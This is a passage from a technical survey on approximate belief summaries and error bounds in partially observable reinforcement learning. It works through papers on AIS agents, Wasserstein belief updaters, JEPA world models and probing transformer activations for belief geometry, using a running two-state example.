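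They compared their agents with a recurrent network trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On three small problems, all the agents did nearly as well as planners that knew the true probabilities. In the rock-collecting problem RockSample, the PPO agent got stuck on a poor policy, while the AIS agents did nearly as well as the planner. The methods did about equally well at steering a drone past a moving ground vehicle.

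The hardest tests were 11 tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simulated grid worlds where the agent sees only the 7 × 7 area in front of it. The AIS agent did better than the PPO agent on most of them. It failed to learn two tasks in which stepping into lava ends the episode, while the PPO agent failed on four that involve keys and locked doors. These experiments, published in 2022, are evidence that training a summary to predict can help an agent learn. They compared the agents' rewards, so they did not test how close the theorem's bound is to the actual loss.

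### A loose bound and a good policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Discrete Approximate Information States in Partially Observable Environments* with an agent restricted to a finite list of summaries, called discrete approximate information states (DAIS). Value iteration can find the best policy for such a model exactly, so a bad result must come from the summaries or their predictions, not from a failed search for a policy.

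Their smallest task was CheeseMaze, a maze of 11 cells in which the agent receives one of seven observations. Moves and observations are deterministic, and only 15 beliefs can arise. For a given number of summaries, the researchers found the grouping of beliefs with the lowest possible prediction loss by using a mixed-integer program, an optimisation method that handles yes-or-no choices.

With 15 summaries there was no prediction loss. With 11 there was some, and the bound on the value error was 17.6, although the actual error was zero. The agent still behaved optimally with only nine. With seven the bound was 189.9, again orders of magnitude above the actual error. One grouping shows why so little value was lost. It merged the cases where the agent was in the bottom left cell, was in the bottom right cell, or was unsure which of the two it was in. The best move is north in all three.

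Yang and colleagues constructed a controller by hand that carries out the optimal policy in CheeseMaze with seven memory states. This controller fails the AIS conditions because they require good predictions after every action, including those the optimal policy never takes. When they gave less weight to some of the transition errors, their program found eight summaries that also recovered the optimal policy. The conditions are therefore sufficient for good control but apparently not necessary.

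In the two-state machine, lowering the bound on lost value can make the agent earn less. Suppose the machine is equally likely to start in A or B, and the agent remembers only the latest report. By symmetry, "A" and "B" have the same value, so errors in predicting the next summary do no harm and the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ) = 20ε. After a report of "A", a bet on A can be worth anything from 0.446 to 0.882, depending on the earlier reports. The midpoint, 0.664, has the smallest worst-case error, with an ε of 0.218 and a bound of 4.4. But 0.664 is less than the 0.7 the agent earns by passing, so an agent with this prediction always passes. If it instead predicts the average value of the bet, 0.78, ε rises to 0.334 and the bound to 6.7, but the agent bets on each report and earns 0.78 a step.

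Most problems have infinitely many possible beliefs, so the mixed-integer program cannot handle them. Yang and colleagues offer two alternatives. One clusters a sample of beliefs by total variation distance and then fits the transition and reward predictions, a step with no suboptimal local optima. The other trains a neural network by gradient descent to group beliefs and make the predictions together. Their justification for clustering, that the Bayes update is linear and so keeps nearby beliefs close, holds only before the division by the probability of the observation. After that division, a surprising report can drive nearby beliefs apart, as in the two-state machine.

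Clustering nevertheless worked better than gradient descent in a task where a robot must navigate a corridor. Over ten runs, the clustered agent's reward was higher and varied less than that of an older planner for continuous problems. The agent also did better than two reinforcement learning algorithms that received the exact belief as input. Those algorithms lost nothing to compression, but they had to learn a policy over a continuous range of beliefs, which was evidently a bigger disadvantage.

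The third task was to push a pile of objects, such as carrot pieces, into a target area, using only a camera image. Yang and colleagues trained a network by gradient descent on 2,000 simulated sequences of 20 random pushes, with images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The agent could push the pile into circles and the shapes of an H and a T, although its model never predicted an image.

### Planning with a simpler model on purpose

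A designer may have an accurate model and still plan with a simpler one to save time. For a robot with a camera, the accurate model might be a neural network that gives the probability of each possible image from each position. A planner that searches through many possible futures would have to run this network too often. In *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2023) let the planner use a simpler observation model instead. They use the total variation distance between the two models to derive a probabilistic bound on the resulting error in value. The designer does part of the calculation beforehand, so the planner never has to run the accurate model. In simulation, they built the bound into an existing planner.

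The two-state machine shows how a distance between sensors can limit an error in value. Suppose the planner assumes a sensor accuracy of 95% when the true figure is 85%. Imagine both sensors watching the same machine, with their errors arranged to coincide as often as possible. Their reports then agree 90% of the time. As long as they have always agreed, any rule for turning reports into bets makes the same bets with either sensor. They have disagreed at least once by step t with probability 1 − 0.9ᵗ, so the value of any such rule differs between the two sensors by at most

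Σₜ 0.9ᵗ (1 − 0.9ᵗ) = 4.7

As in the AIS theorem, the limit on value loss is twice as large. That makes it 9.5, which is vacuous because even the best agent earns at most 9.

Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, allow errors in the transition probabilities as well. They compare how the belief changes in the true model and in the simpler one. For any belief and action, each model gives a distribution over the next belief. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most

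m = (3D/2) × (d_T + d_Q)

where D is the largest distance between two states, and d_T and d_Q are the largest L1 errors in the transition and observation probabilities. If L and L̂ are the Lipschitz constants of the optimal value in the true and the simpler model, the optimal values in the two models differ by at most γLm/(1 − γ). An agent that uses the simpler model's best policy in the true environment loses at most

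γ/(1 − γ) × (L + L̂) × m

This assumes that the agent still updates its belief with the true model, and uses the simpler one only to choose a policy.

For the overrated sensor, d_Q is 0.2 and d_T is zero. If A and B are one unit apart, D is 1 and m is 0.3. A change of x in the belief changes the expected reward of a bet by 0.8x, and the prediction step shrinks the change in belief to 0.8x. For this machine, the sensor's report leaves the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the next belief at 0.8x. Adding up the effects on all later rewards gives a Lipschitz constant L of at most 0.8/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.86, and the same holds for the 95% sensor. The value error is therefore at most 7.7, and the value loss is at most 15.4. The agent actually loses nothing, because the best betting rule for a correctly updated belief does not depend on the sensor's accuracy. For this bound to guarantee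 a loss of at most 1, the planner would have to know the sensor's accuracy to within about 0.65 percentage points.

Demirci and colleagues also give general formulas for the Lipschitz constant, so a designer does not have to work it out for each problem. For the two-state machine, even their better formula requires γ to be below 0.52, as Kara and Yüksel's alternative theorem did, so it gives no bound for γ = 0.9.

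If the agent also updates its belief with the simpler model, its belief will drift from the exact one. Demirci and colleagues account for this drift by adding a term proportional to the discounted sum of the expected Wasserstein distances between the two beliefs. The size of this term depends on whether belief errors fade or build up.

### Rounding states and readings

A common way to simplify a model is to round a continuous state to a grid. The L1 distance is no help in judging this. A continuous distribution gives zero probability to the grid points themselves, so its L1 distance from any distribution on the grid is 2, however fine the grid. Demirci and colleagues therefore prove a version of their result that uses the Wasserstein distance w between the transition models:

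m = (3D/2) × (L_Q w + d_Q) + w

It requires a limit L_Q on how fast the distribution of sensor readings changes, measured in L1, as the state changes. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor one metre long and the planner rounds the end point of each move to the nearest centimetre. Rounding moves probability by at most 0.005 metres, so w is at most 0.005. With L_Q = 2 per metre and an exact sensor model, m is at most 0.02. The L1 version would give a limit of 3, although two beliefs about a position in this corridor can be at most 1 apart.

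Demirci and colleagues use counterexamples to show that errors in the sensor model still have to be small in L1, and a simple case shows why. A sensor that reads 0 in one of two states and 0.001 in the other reveals the state completely, while one that always reads 0 reveals nothing, yet the Wasserstein distance between them is tiny because their readings never differ by more than 0.001. If a designer rounds both states and readings to grids and the conditions of the paper's theorems hold, the bound on lost value shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing.

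Readings with no upper or lower limit need an extra bin for extreme values, because no finite set of small bins can cover them all. *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) considers systems that move continuously under random noise and have Gaussian sensor errors. It puts all extreme readings into a single overflow bin, which rarely matters if the designer sets its boundary far enough out. The loss from rounding the readings then vanishes as the other bins get narrower.

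Rounding can also give ε and δ directly, even when the probabilities are unknown. In *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023), the agent keeps the set of states consistent with its history and prepares for the worst of them. Rounding each of these states to the nearest grid point gives an approximate information state for worst-case control. A designer who knows the system's Lipschitz constants can calculate ε and δ from those constants and the grid spacing before collecting any data.

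## Training a neural model whose error can be bounded

A designer can start from a bound on the value error, write each term as an average over the agent's experience, and train a neural network to reduce those averages. After training, the designer puts the remaining value of each term back into the bound, because a network has no grid spacing from which to calculate ε and δ in advance. This works only if the data are good enough to estimate every term and a good network can make every term small.

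### Losses taken from a bound

Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2024), in *The Wasserstein Believer*, used this approach to build a system called the Wasserstein Belief Updater. It has three parts, which take turns learning:

- The latent model has an encoder that turns the world's hidden state and the latest observation into a latent state. Other networks predict the reward, the next latent state and the observation that goes with each latent state.
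- The belief updater takes the old belief over latent states, the action and the new observation, and produces the new belief.
- The policy chooses actions from the vector of numbers that describes this belief.

The encoder takes the true hidden state as an input, so training is possible only where the designer has access to that state, such as in a simulator or a laboratory with extra sensors. The trained agent does not need the hidden state, because its belief updater and policy use only actions and observations.

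The bound contains six losses, each an average over the histories that the agent's own policy produces:

- L_R is the difference between the model's reward and the true one.
- L_T is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution over the next latent state and the true one.
- L_O is the total variation distance between the model's observations and the real ones.
- L_B is the Wasserstein distance between the agent's belief and the belief that exact Bayes updates in the latent model would give.
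- G_R is the difference between the model's reward in the actual latent state and its reward in a latent state drawn from the agent's belief.
- G_T is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions over the next latent state that follow from those same two latent states.

Let V be the true value of a policy after some history and V̄ its value in the latent model. If R\* is the largest reward in the model and K = R\*/(1 − γ), the average of |V − V̄| over histories is at most

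[L_R + G_R + R\* L_B + γK (L_T + G_T + L_O + L_B)]/(1 − γ)

In the two-state machine, R\* is 0.9, the expected reward for betting on A when the machine is in A. An error of 0.01 then adds 0.1 to the bound if it is in L_R, 0.81 if in L_T, and 0.9 if in L_B.

Training cannot bring all six losses to zero if the agent stays unsure of the state. Even with a perfect latent model and perfect beliefs, the machine's true state and a state drawn from the exact belief differ about 18% of the time once the known start no longer matters. When they differ, the distributions over the next state are 0.8 apart, so G_T is about 0.147. G_T alone adds 12 to the bound, although no value exceeds 10 and the true error is zero. The bound can be tight only where observations leave the agent nearly certain of everything that affects what happens next.

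The bound also compares two values of the same policy, so it doesn't directly limit value loss. The best policy may lead to histories that the trained policy rarely produces, and the measured losses provide little information about those. A second theorem, for the optimal policy, limits how much the values of two histories can differ when the agent's beliefs after them are close. However, it multiplies the losses by the sum of 1/P for the two histories, where P is a history's probability. The two-state machine has 1,024 possible sequences of ten reports, so this sum averages at least 2,048.

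### What the training minimises instead

Minimising a Wasserstein distance usually requires an extra network and samples from both distributions, and sampling from the exact belief update is difficult. Avalos and colleagues therefore train the belief updater to minimise a KL divergence, which requires samples only from the learned belief. If the latent states are discrete, a small divergence implies a small Wasserstein distance, by Pinsker's inequality. In a preprint of the same paper, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) noted that guarantees follow only as the divergence approaches zero. In the two-state machine, even a divergence of 0.00025 allows an L_B of about 0.011, which adds 1 to the bound.

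This divergence takes its average under the learned belief, the reverse of the usual order, so it penalises an agent less for ruling out something possible. If an agent is certain of A when the exact belief gives A a probability of 0.614, its loss is 0.488, but would be infinite in the usual order.

The training loss also compares the learned and exact updates one step at a time, starting both from the agent's current belief, while L_B compares the beliefs after the whole history. A low training loss therefore makes L_B small only if earlier errors fade, which depends on the environment's mixing and observability.

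Avalos and colleagues compared the Wasserstein Belief Updater with an agent that used a recurrent network and with DVRL, an earlier method that learns beliefs with a particle filter. They ran each method five times per task. In one task, the agent saw one card per step from two shuffled decks and had to name the suit of the card it had seen eight steps earlier. Only the Wasserstein Belief Updater showed that it could remember that far back. In a pole-balancing task with hidden velocities, the recurrent agent learned faster, but the Wasserstein Belief Updater eventually matched it. The Wasserstein Belief Updater scored highest in a version of Space Invaders that hid which way the aliens were moving and made friendly and enemy fire look alike. It also learned faster than the recurrent agent when observations were noisy, though the recurrent agent eventually did about as well.

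As with the agents that Subramanian and colleagues trained, these comparisons of reward don't show how close the bound is to the actual error.

### Predicting one's own next latent state

A designer who never sees the hidden state can instead train a network to predict its own next latent state. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) calls the latent state self-predictive if it also predicts the expected reward. A self-predictive latent state is the exact version of an approximate information state, so it loses no value. Without reward prediction, training ensures only that the latent state contains enough to predict the next one.

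The reward condition need not have its own loss. Ni and colleagues prove that it follows if the agent learns the optimal values and its summary predicts the next latent state. Write Q(z, a) for the value of taking action a in latent state z and then acting optimally. The expected reward must be

Q(z, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)]

For example, if passing has a Q of 8.0 and the best value at the next step averages 8.11, then the reward for passing must be 8.0 − 0.9 × 8.11 ≈ 0.7. The result assumes both the values and the predictions are exact, so it doesn't show how much an error in either would affect the reward.

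A network can predict its next latent state with low error without learning to forecast anything useful, as Zhu's constant encoder does. Researchers call this collapse. It can happen gradually, because halving every latent vector cuts the squared prediction error to a quarter without improving the forecast. It can also be partial, with the network using only a few of its latent dimensions.

A common remedy is the stop-gradient. Each training step treats the next latent state as a fixed target and changes the encoder only to improve the prediction, so the network cannot reduce its loss by moving the target closer. The target can come from the current encoder or from a slowly updated average of earlier versions. Ni and colleagues prove that this prevents collapse when the encoder and predictor are linear and the predictor is always optimal for the current encoder. The errors of the best linear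 predictor are uncorrelated with the latent state, so no small rescaling or mixing of the latent dimensions would reduce the loss. The encoder's columns therefore keep their initial lengths and the angles between them throughout training, and dimensions that start independent remain so.

The paper's experiments with nonlinear networks mostly agreed with the linear theorem. In simulated robot control tasks, encoders initially used all 50 latent dimensions. Without the stop-gradient, they came to use far fewer, and the agents earned less reward. On 20 grid-world tasks, encoders trained against a slowly updated average of their weights kept their dimensions. Those trained against the current encoder lost some even with the stop-gradient, though fewer than those without it. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of target, so it doesn't explain this difference.

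Self-prediction was also more robust to irrelevant detail. When Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted latent states. In the grid worlds, where observations had no such noise, predicting observations worked better.

A low self-prediction loss is hard to turn into an error bound. A network trained with squared error learns to predict only the average next latent state. In the two-state machine, if the latent state is the belief p, the average next belief is 0.1 + 0.8p however accurate the sensor is. A model could predict this average perfectly without capturing how informative the next report will be. The loss also includes unavoidable noise. At the start, when p = 1, the next belief will be either 0.981 or 0.614, so even a perfect prediction of the average has an expected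 squared error of 0.023. Neither problem arises in a deterministic environment, where the next latent state always equals its average.

### What a latent state of dimension k leaves out

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a network that learns by predicting its own encoding of a later observation. Recent systems use such models to plan robot actions. A planner encodes the current observation and the goal, then looks for actions whose predicted encoding is closest to the goal's. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask how large the regret of these plans can be, where regret is how much lower the chance of reaching the goal is under the chosen plan than under the best one.

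Let f be the encoder, which turns an observation x into k numbers, and let g be the predictor. For an action a and the next observation x⁺, the training loss is the average of

‖g(f(x), a) − f(x⁺)‖² + [g(f(x), a) · f(x′)]²

where x′ is a next observation drawn at random from another case with the same action. The second term prevents collapse by penalising predictions that resemble unrelated observations.

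Cui and colleagues prove that minimising this loss amounts to approximating a table for each action, with a row for every current observation and a column for every next one. Each entry is the probability of that pair divided by the square root of the product of the two observations' own probabilities. An encoder with k dimensions can reproduce only a table of rank k, which is a sum of k simple patterns. The strength of each pattern in the original table is its singular value σᵢ, numbered from largest to smallest. The error of the best approximation is therefore the sum of σᵢ² over the patterns left out.

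For one-step plans, their results combine to give

expected regret ≤ 2c₀ √(maxₐ Σ σᵢ²(a) + sample error), with the sum over i > k

The constant c₀ compares how common goals and starting observations are, and equals 1 if all observations are equally common. The sum under the root is the approximation error, which no amount of data can remove. The sample error comes from limited training data and depends on the number of training cases n and on how easily the networks can fit random noise. For plans of T steps, the bound is multiplied by T and has a larger constant, and the proof requires a deterministic environment.

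A larger k reduces the approximation error but increases the sample error. Suppose the agent can see the two-state machine directly and finds it in A half the time. The table's singular values are 1 and 0.8, so the approximation error is 0.64 when k = 1 and zero when k = 2. The largest singular value always belongs to a constant pattern, so the best one-dimensional encoder gives A and B the same code. With ten independent machines there are 1,024 possible observations, and the bound on regret falls below 1 only when k is at least 1,011. Ten bits would describe the states of all ten machines, but this theory requires the probabilities to come from products of the encodings, which takes many more dimensions.

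The sample error grows quickly with k. If no output of the networks exceeds 1 in size, one part of it is

(8k + 2k²) × (√(ln(2/p)/n) + p)

where p is the probability that the guarantee fails. With k = 10, keeping this part to 0.01 takes about 12 billion training cases, and the limit on regret is still 0.2. With k = 100 it takes more than 5,000 times as many. Predicting raw observations corresponds to an encoder that leaves everything out of the compression, so it has no approximation error but the largest sample error.

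In the theorems, the step from training loss to regret assumes that every encoding has length 1, but the formula for the approximation error does not. For the visible two-state machine, a perfect match would need an inner product of 1.8 between the prediction and the encoding of an unchanged state, but the inner product of two vectors of length 1 is at most 1. If encodings must have length 1, the approximation error is at least 0.32 for every k and the bound on regret is at least 1.13. That bound is vacuous because regret is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1. The combined theorem as printed also contains a constant of at least 1 that the separate theorems do not need.

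Cui and colleagues' experiments support the general idea of the trade-off. In a simulated task of steering a point to a goal, predicting encodings worked about as well as predicting observations when the task was short, but much better when observations were noisy and the task needed 25 planning steps. In a separate test, a robot had to push an object into position. Combining encodings from two layers of the network raised the success rate from 64.0% to as much as 77.3% at a horizon of 25 steps, and from 6.7% to as much as 14.0% at 75 steps. Using two copies of the same layer gave only 68.0% and 8.0%, which is consistent with extra dimensions helping only when they carry new information. These tests measured success rates and did not compare the numerical bound with the actual regret.

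The authors' added term appears harmless in practice. When they included it in the training of LeWorldModel, an existing JEPA, the model succeeded in one to four more episodes out of 150 on each of the three tasks.

### Recovering the true state and dynamics

A model may predict its own encodings well even though they don't match the true state. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, ask when training must recover the state and the effects of actions. They assume that each observation reveals the full state, though possibly in a distorted form, and that the state z changes linearly with Gaussian noise:

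z′ = Az + Ba + noise

The encoder's outputs must follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which rules out collapse. A rotation or reflection of the state z would fit the data equally well, so training can at best recover Qz, where Q is some rotation or reflection.

Recovery depends on how predictable each direction of the state is. Let λ be the share of the variance in a direction that the present state and action predict. A nonlinear feature, such as the square of a coordinate, can have a predictable share of up to λ² for the most predictable direction. If the two directions of a state have shares of 0.6 and 0.3, the square of the first has a share of up to 0.36. A network could then lower its loss by encoding that square and dropping the second direction. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by requiring a positive spectral gap:

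μ = λ_min − λ_max²

If μ is positive and the actions in the data vary in every direction even when the state is known, perfect training recovers both the state and the dynamics. For imperfect training, they separate two errors. The encoder error Δ_enc is how far the loss would exceed its minimum if the encoder had the best possible predictor. The predictor error Δ_pred is the average squared difference between the actual predictor and that best one. The average squared error in predicting the next state is then at most

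C Δ_pred + C (1 + ‖A‖²) Δ_enc/μ

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. Only the encoder error is divided by the gap, because a small gap lets an encoder mix in the wrong features with little effect on the loss. Better training of the predictor cannot repair this.

Zhang and colleagues don't give a value for C, but their proof implies that 8 is enough. In their test system, ‖A‖² is 0.3. With Δ_enc = 0.001 and no predictor error, the bound is 0.26 for a gap of 0.04 and 0.043 for a gap of 0.24. The predictable part of the next state has a variance of 1.0 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so the same encoder error allows a relative error of up to 26% in the first and 3.6% in the second. An excess of 0.001 over the minimum loss would be hard to notice, because unavoidable noise makes that minimum 1.0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

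The bound covers only actions like those in the data. Let ρ be the smallest variance of the agent's actions in any direction for a given state. Zhang and colleagues show that a predictor can have an average squared error of ε on the data but ε/ρ when actions vary equally in every direction with a variance of 1. If the data come from a fixed rule plus random exploration with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error can be 100 times as large. This may explain why MuZero predicts poorly for actions its agent rarely chose. It also matters for planning, because a planner has to compare actions the agent may have rarely tried.

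Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions with two-dimensional states and four kinds of distorted observation, using 100,000 transitions and five runs for each setting. Errors fell as the less predictable direction became more predictable. They changed smoothly as the gap passed through zero, so a positive gap is enough for good recovery, but recovery does not suddenly fail when the gap turns negative. When the state fully determined the agent's actions, the model predicted the effects of those actions well but made large errors on other actions. More exploration reduced these errors and brought six-step plans closer to their goals.

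### What the designer has to know

The results rest on different assumptions, and only some of their quantities can be measured in a trained network.

| Result | Data | Networks | Environment | Can a designer compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value bound for the Wasserstein Belief Updater | True state visible in training; histories from the policy being judged | Encoder, latent model and belief updater; discrete latent states if KL replaces Wasserstein distance | Regular resets, or a stable long-run distribution of histories | Mostly, in a simulator; L_B also needs exact updates over the latent states |
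| Stop-gradient theorem | Averages over all the training data | Linear, with the best predictor at every moment | Summary uses a fixed number of recent steps | It gives no error bound, but the number of dimensions in use is measurable |
| JEPA planning bound | Independent samples; goals equally common on average after every action | Bounded outputs of length 1 | Next observation depends only on the present one and the action; deterministic for longer plans | Only in small, known worlds, because it needs the probabilities of observations |
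| Identifiability bound | Unlimited data; Gaussian actions that vary in every direction | Exactly Gaussian encodings; a flexible, continuous predictor | Linear dynamics with Gaussian noise; observations reveal the full state | Only when the true dynamics are known, because Δ_enc and μ depend on them |

Neither of the 2026 bounds covers the two-state machine with its noisy sensor. A designer could treat the last few reports as a single observation, which would bring the machine closer to what the JEPA bound assumes, but would then have to add the error from discarding earlier reports. Combining reports wouldn't satisfy the identifiability theorem, because no number of noisy reports reveals the machine's state with certainty.

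## Reading an agent's beliefs from its activations

Most trained networks were not designed with an error bound in mind, so before applying a belief bound to one, an evaluator has to find its beliefs in its activations, the numbers its layers compute for each input. The usual tool is a probe, a small decoder that learns to turn activations into a belief.

### Training and testing a probe

The procedure has five steps:

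1. Run the agent through many histories and compute the exact belief after each one by Bayes' rule. If the probabilities are unknown but a simulator shows the true state, record the state instead.
2. Record the activations after each history, at one layer or several.
3. Fit the probe. A linear probe estimates the belief b from the activations a as b ≈ Wa + c, with W and c chosen to minimise the squared error. A non-linear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network.
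4. Test the probe on histories it has not seen. The standard score is R², the share of the variation in the labels that the probe accounts for. As a control, repeat the fit with the labels shuffled.
5. Check that the agent acts on what the probe decoded. Either compare its actions with those that suit the decoded belief, or overwrite that belief in the activations and see whether the outputs change to match.

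R² must be converted to an error in the belief before it can be used in a bound. In the two-state machine, exact beliefs have a standard deviation of about 0.40 once the effect of the known starting state has faded. An R² of 0.99 then leaves a root-mean-square error of 0.04 in the probability of A, or 0.08 in L1 distance. An R² of 0.83 leaves an L1 error of 0.33. These are average errors, and the worst-case error can be larger.

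### The agent's error and the probe's error

Suppose the machine is equally likely to start in A or B, and the first report is "A". Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.85, but the probe outputs 0.70.

The agent may wrongly take the sensor to be only 70% accurate, in which case its belief is 0.70 and the probe has decoded it correctly. Or the agent's belief may be 0.85 and the probe may be wrong. A probe fitted by least squares pulls its estimates towards the average when other information interferes with the signal. If that interference has three quarters as much variance as the belief itself, the probe divides every deviation from 0.5 by 1.75, which turns 0.85 into 0.70 on average.

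A probe trained on exact beliefs can hide the agent's errors by learning to correct them. If the agent's belief after one report is always 0.70 or 0.30, but the exact belief is 0.85 or 0.15, a linear probe can map the agent's values to the exact ones and reach an R² of 1. An evaluator who took the probe's output for the agent's belief would wrongly conclude that the agent makes no error.

| Agent's belief in A | Probe's output | Agent's L1 error | Probe's L1 error | Agent's action | Agent's forecast of another "A" |
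|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | Pass | 0.564 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | Bet on A | 0.696 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Pass | 0.564 |

The gap between the probe's output and the exact belief differs from the agent's error by at most the probe's error. If the gap is 0.30 and the probe is off by at most 0.10, the agent's error is between 0.20 and 0.40. Nobody can measure the probe's error directly, because that would require already knowing the agent's belief. The evidence has to come from what the network does, as in the last two columns. Here the action shows which of the two candidate beliefs the agent holds, because betting on A becomes worthwhile at a belief of 0.75, which lies between them. If the candidates were 0.98 and 0.80, the agent would bet on A either way, and only its forecasts would differ.

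More flexible probes make the problem worse. Activations often still contain the recent reports, so a large enough probe could itself apply Bayes' rule to them. The probe's success would then be no evidence about the agent's belief.

### Belief geometry in small transformers

An agent may also lack accurate beliefs about things it does not need. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) studied recurrent networks that learn the values of actions. During training, their hidden states came to share more information with beliefs about variables that matter for control, and less with beliefs about irrelevant ones. If a probe finds no belief about an irrelevant variable, the missing belief is therefore not a cause of value loss.

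Later work has focused on transformers, the networks behind current language models, which read a sequence of tokens and predict the next one. Their layers pass information through the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions or rewards. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states, so every belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal. Using a linear probe, the researchers found a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations formed nearly the same fractal. The result held when they fitted the probe to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they fitted it to shuffled labels,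 it mapped everything to the middle of the triangle.

A second process, RRXOR, has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but not for later ones. The probe could not recover these beliefs from the last layer alone, but it could from all the layers together. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had therefore learned distinctions that it did not need to predict the next token, and lost them before the output.

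The follow-ups show where such networks depart from Bayes' rule. Exact updating works through a history one step at a time, whereas attention, the operation that combines information from different positions, adds up contributions from all of them at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single layer of attention could do with Mess3. It can start from the long-run distribution π and add a separate correction for each token:

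π + Σₛ [P(present state | token s) − π]

In the two-state machine, a report from n steps ago would add or subtract 0.35 × 0.8ⁿ. After "A" then "A", the sum is 1.13, which is too large to be a probability, while the exact belief is 0.953. After "B" then "A", the sum is 0.57 and the exact belief is 0.615. In the trained transformers, activations just after attention closely matched the formula for a middle range of sensor accuracies, and less closely outside it. An MLP in the same layer then stretched the pattern close to the Bayesian one.

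The design of the network can also prevent this. If the two-state machine switched with probability 0.9, the factor 0.8 would become −0.8, and older reports would count alternately for and against A. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single attention head cannot produce this pattern. In the equivalent Mess3 processes, transformers with one head had an incomplete belief geometry and made worse predictions, but adding a second head solved the problem.

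Networks can also drop correlations. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single token at each step. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. When the processes were independent, so that separate beliefs lose no information, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations.

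The researchers then replaced some of the tokens at random, which made the exact beliefs about the five processes correlated. Within a few hundred training steps, the networks still used about 10 dimensions, and only later added more to recover the lost information. When replacements were rare, the networks kept the smaller representation throughout training. They learned the same simplification that Boyen and Koller's method makes by design.

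Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this to pairs of simulated agents that respond to each other's outputs. Linear probes recovered the exact belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then overwrote the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. In KL divergence, the edit closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and an exact match with the Bayesian predictions for the new belief. The edit's success is much stronger evidence than the probes' good fit, although the method did not work for every process they tried.

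### Language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models that had not been trained for such tasks. They gave each model 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the exact beliefs late in the sequence with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers overwrote these beliefs, the models' predictions moved towards those that the new beliefs implied. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect.

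The models' actual predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as accurately as a program that remembers only the last three to five letters. Decoders trained on intermediate layers were usually more accurate than the model's own output. This resembles the last row of the table above, where the probe's output is more accurate than the belief the agent acts on. Using the probe's error in a bound would underestimate the error in the model's behaviour.

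The general structure of the activations can also contribute to a high R². Balcells and colleagues tried sequences in which every letter was independent of the others, so there was no hidden state to follow. In three of the four families of processes, the probe still recovered a surprisingly large part of the belief that the recent letters would have implied.

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a transformer on two million simulated poker hands. A non-linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand with about 98% accuracy, and a linear one with about 80%. The chance of winning, which depends on cards the player cannot see, was harder to decode. The probe's output correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulated games, so it accounted for about 35% of their variation. The rest could be due to the model, the probe or the estimates.

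### Maps decoded from a grid-world agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's actions with its decoded beliefs. The agent, OpenAI's open language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal cell in grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. It received the whole grid as text, so it had no reason to be uncertain about any cell. Any mistake in a decoded map therefore came from the model or the probe.

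The researchers gave each probe the model's activations and the coordinates of a cell, and trained it to predict what the cell contained. An MLP probe was right about 70% of the time, with a best result of 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe was right 39.1% of the time on the same grids. In the decoded maps, the MLP probe usually labelled the true positions of the agent and the goal correctly, but gave the same labels to several neighbouring cells. Its single best guess for either position was on average less than two steps from the true position. It identified walls less reliably.

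On average, 82.5% of the agent's actions were optimal on the decoded map. Of the actions that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that inaccurate beliefs cause many of the failures.

Other results make this less certain. About 87% of actions were optimal in the real grid, so the real grid explained the agent's behaviour better than the decoded map did. That would be surprising if the map accurately recorded the agent's beliefs, and it suggests that a good part of the error came from the probe. Some wrong moves must also have fitted the decoded map by chance, especially in open grids, where two of the four moves are often optimal. In a maze without loops, only one is. The share of wrong moves that fitted the decoded map was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes, although the probe's trouble with walls may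 also have lowered the second figure.

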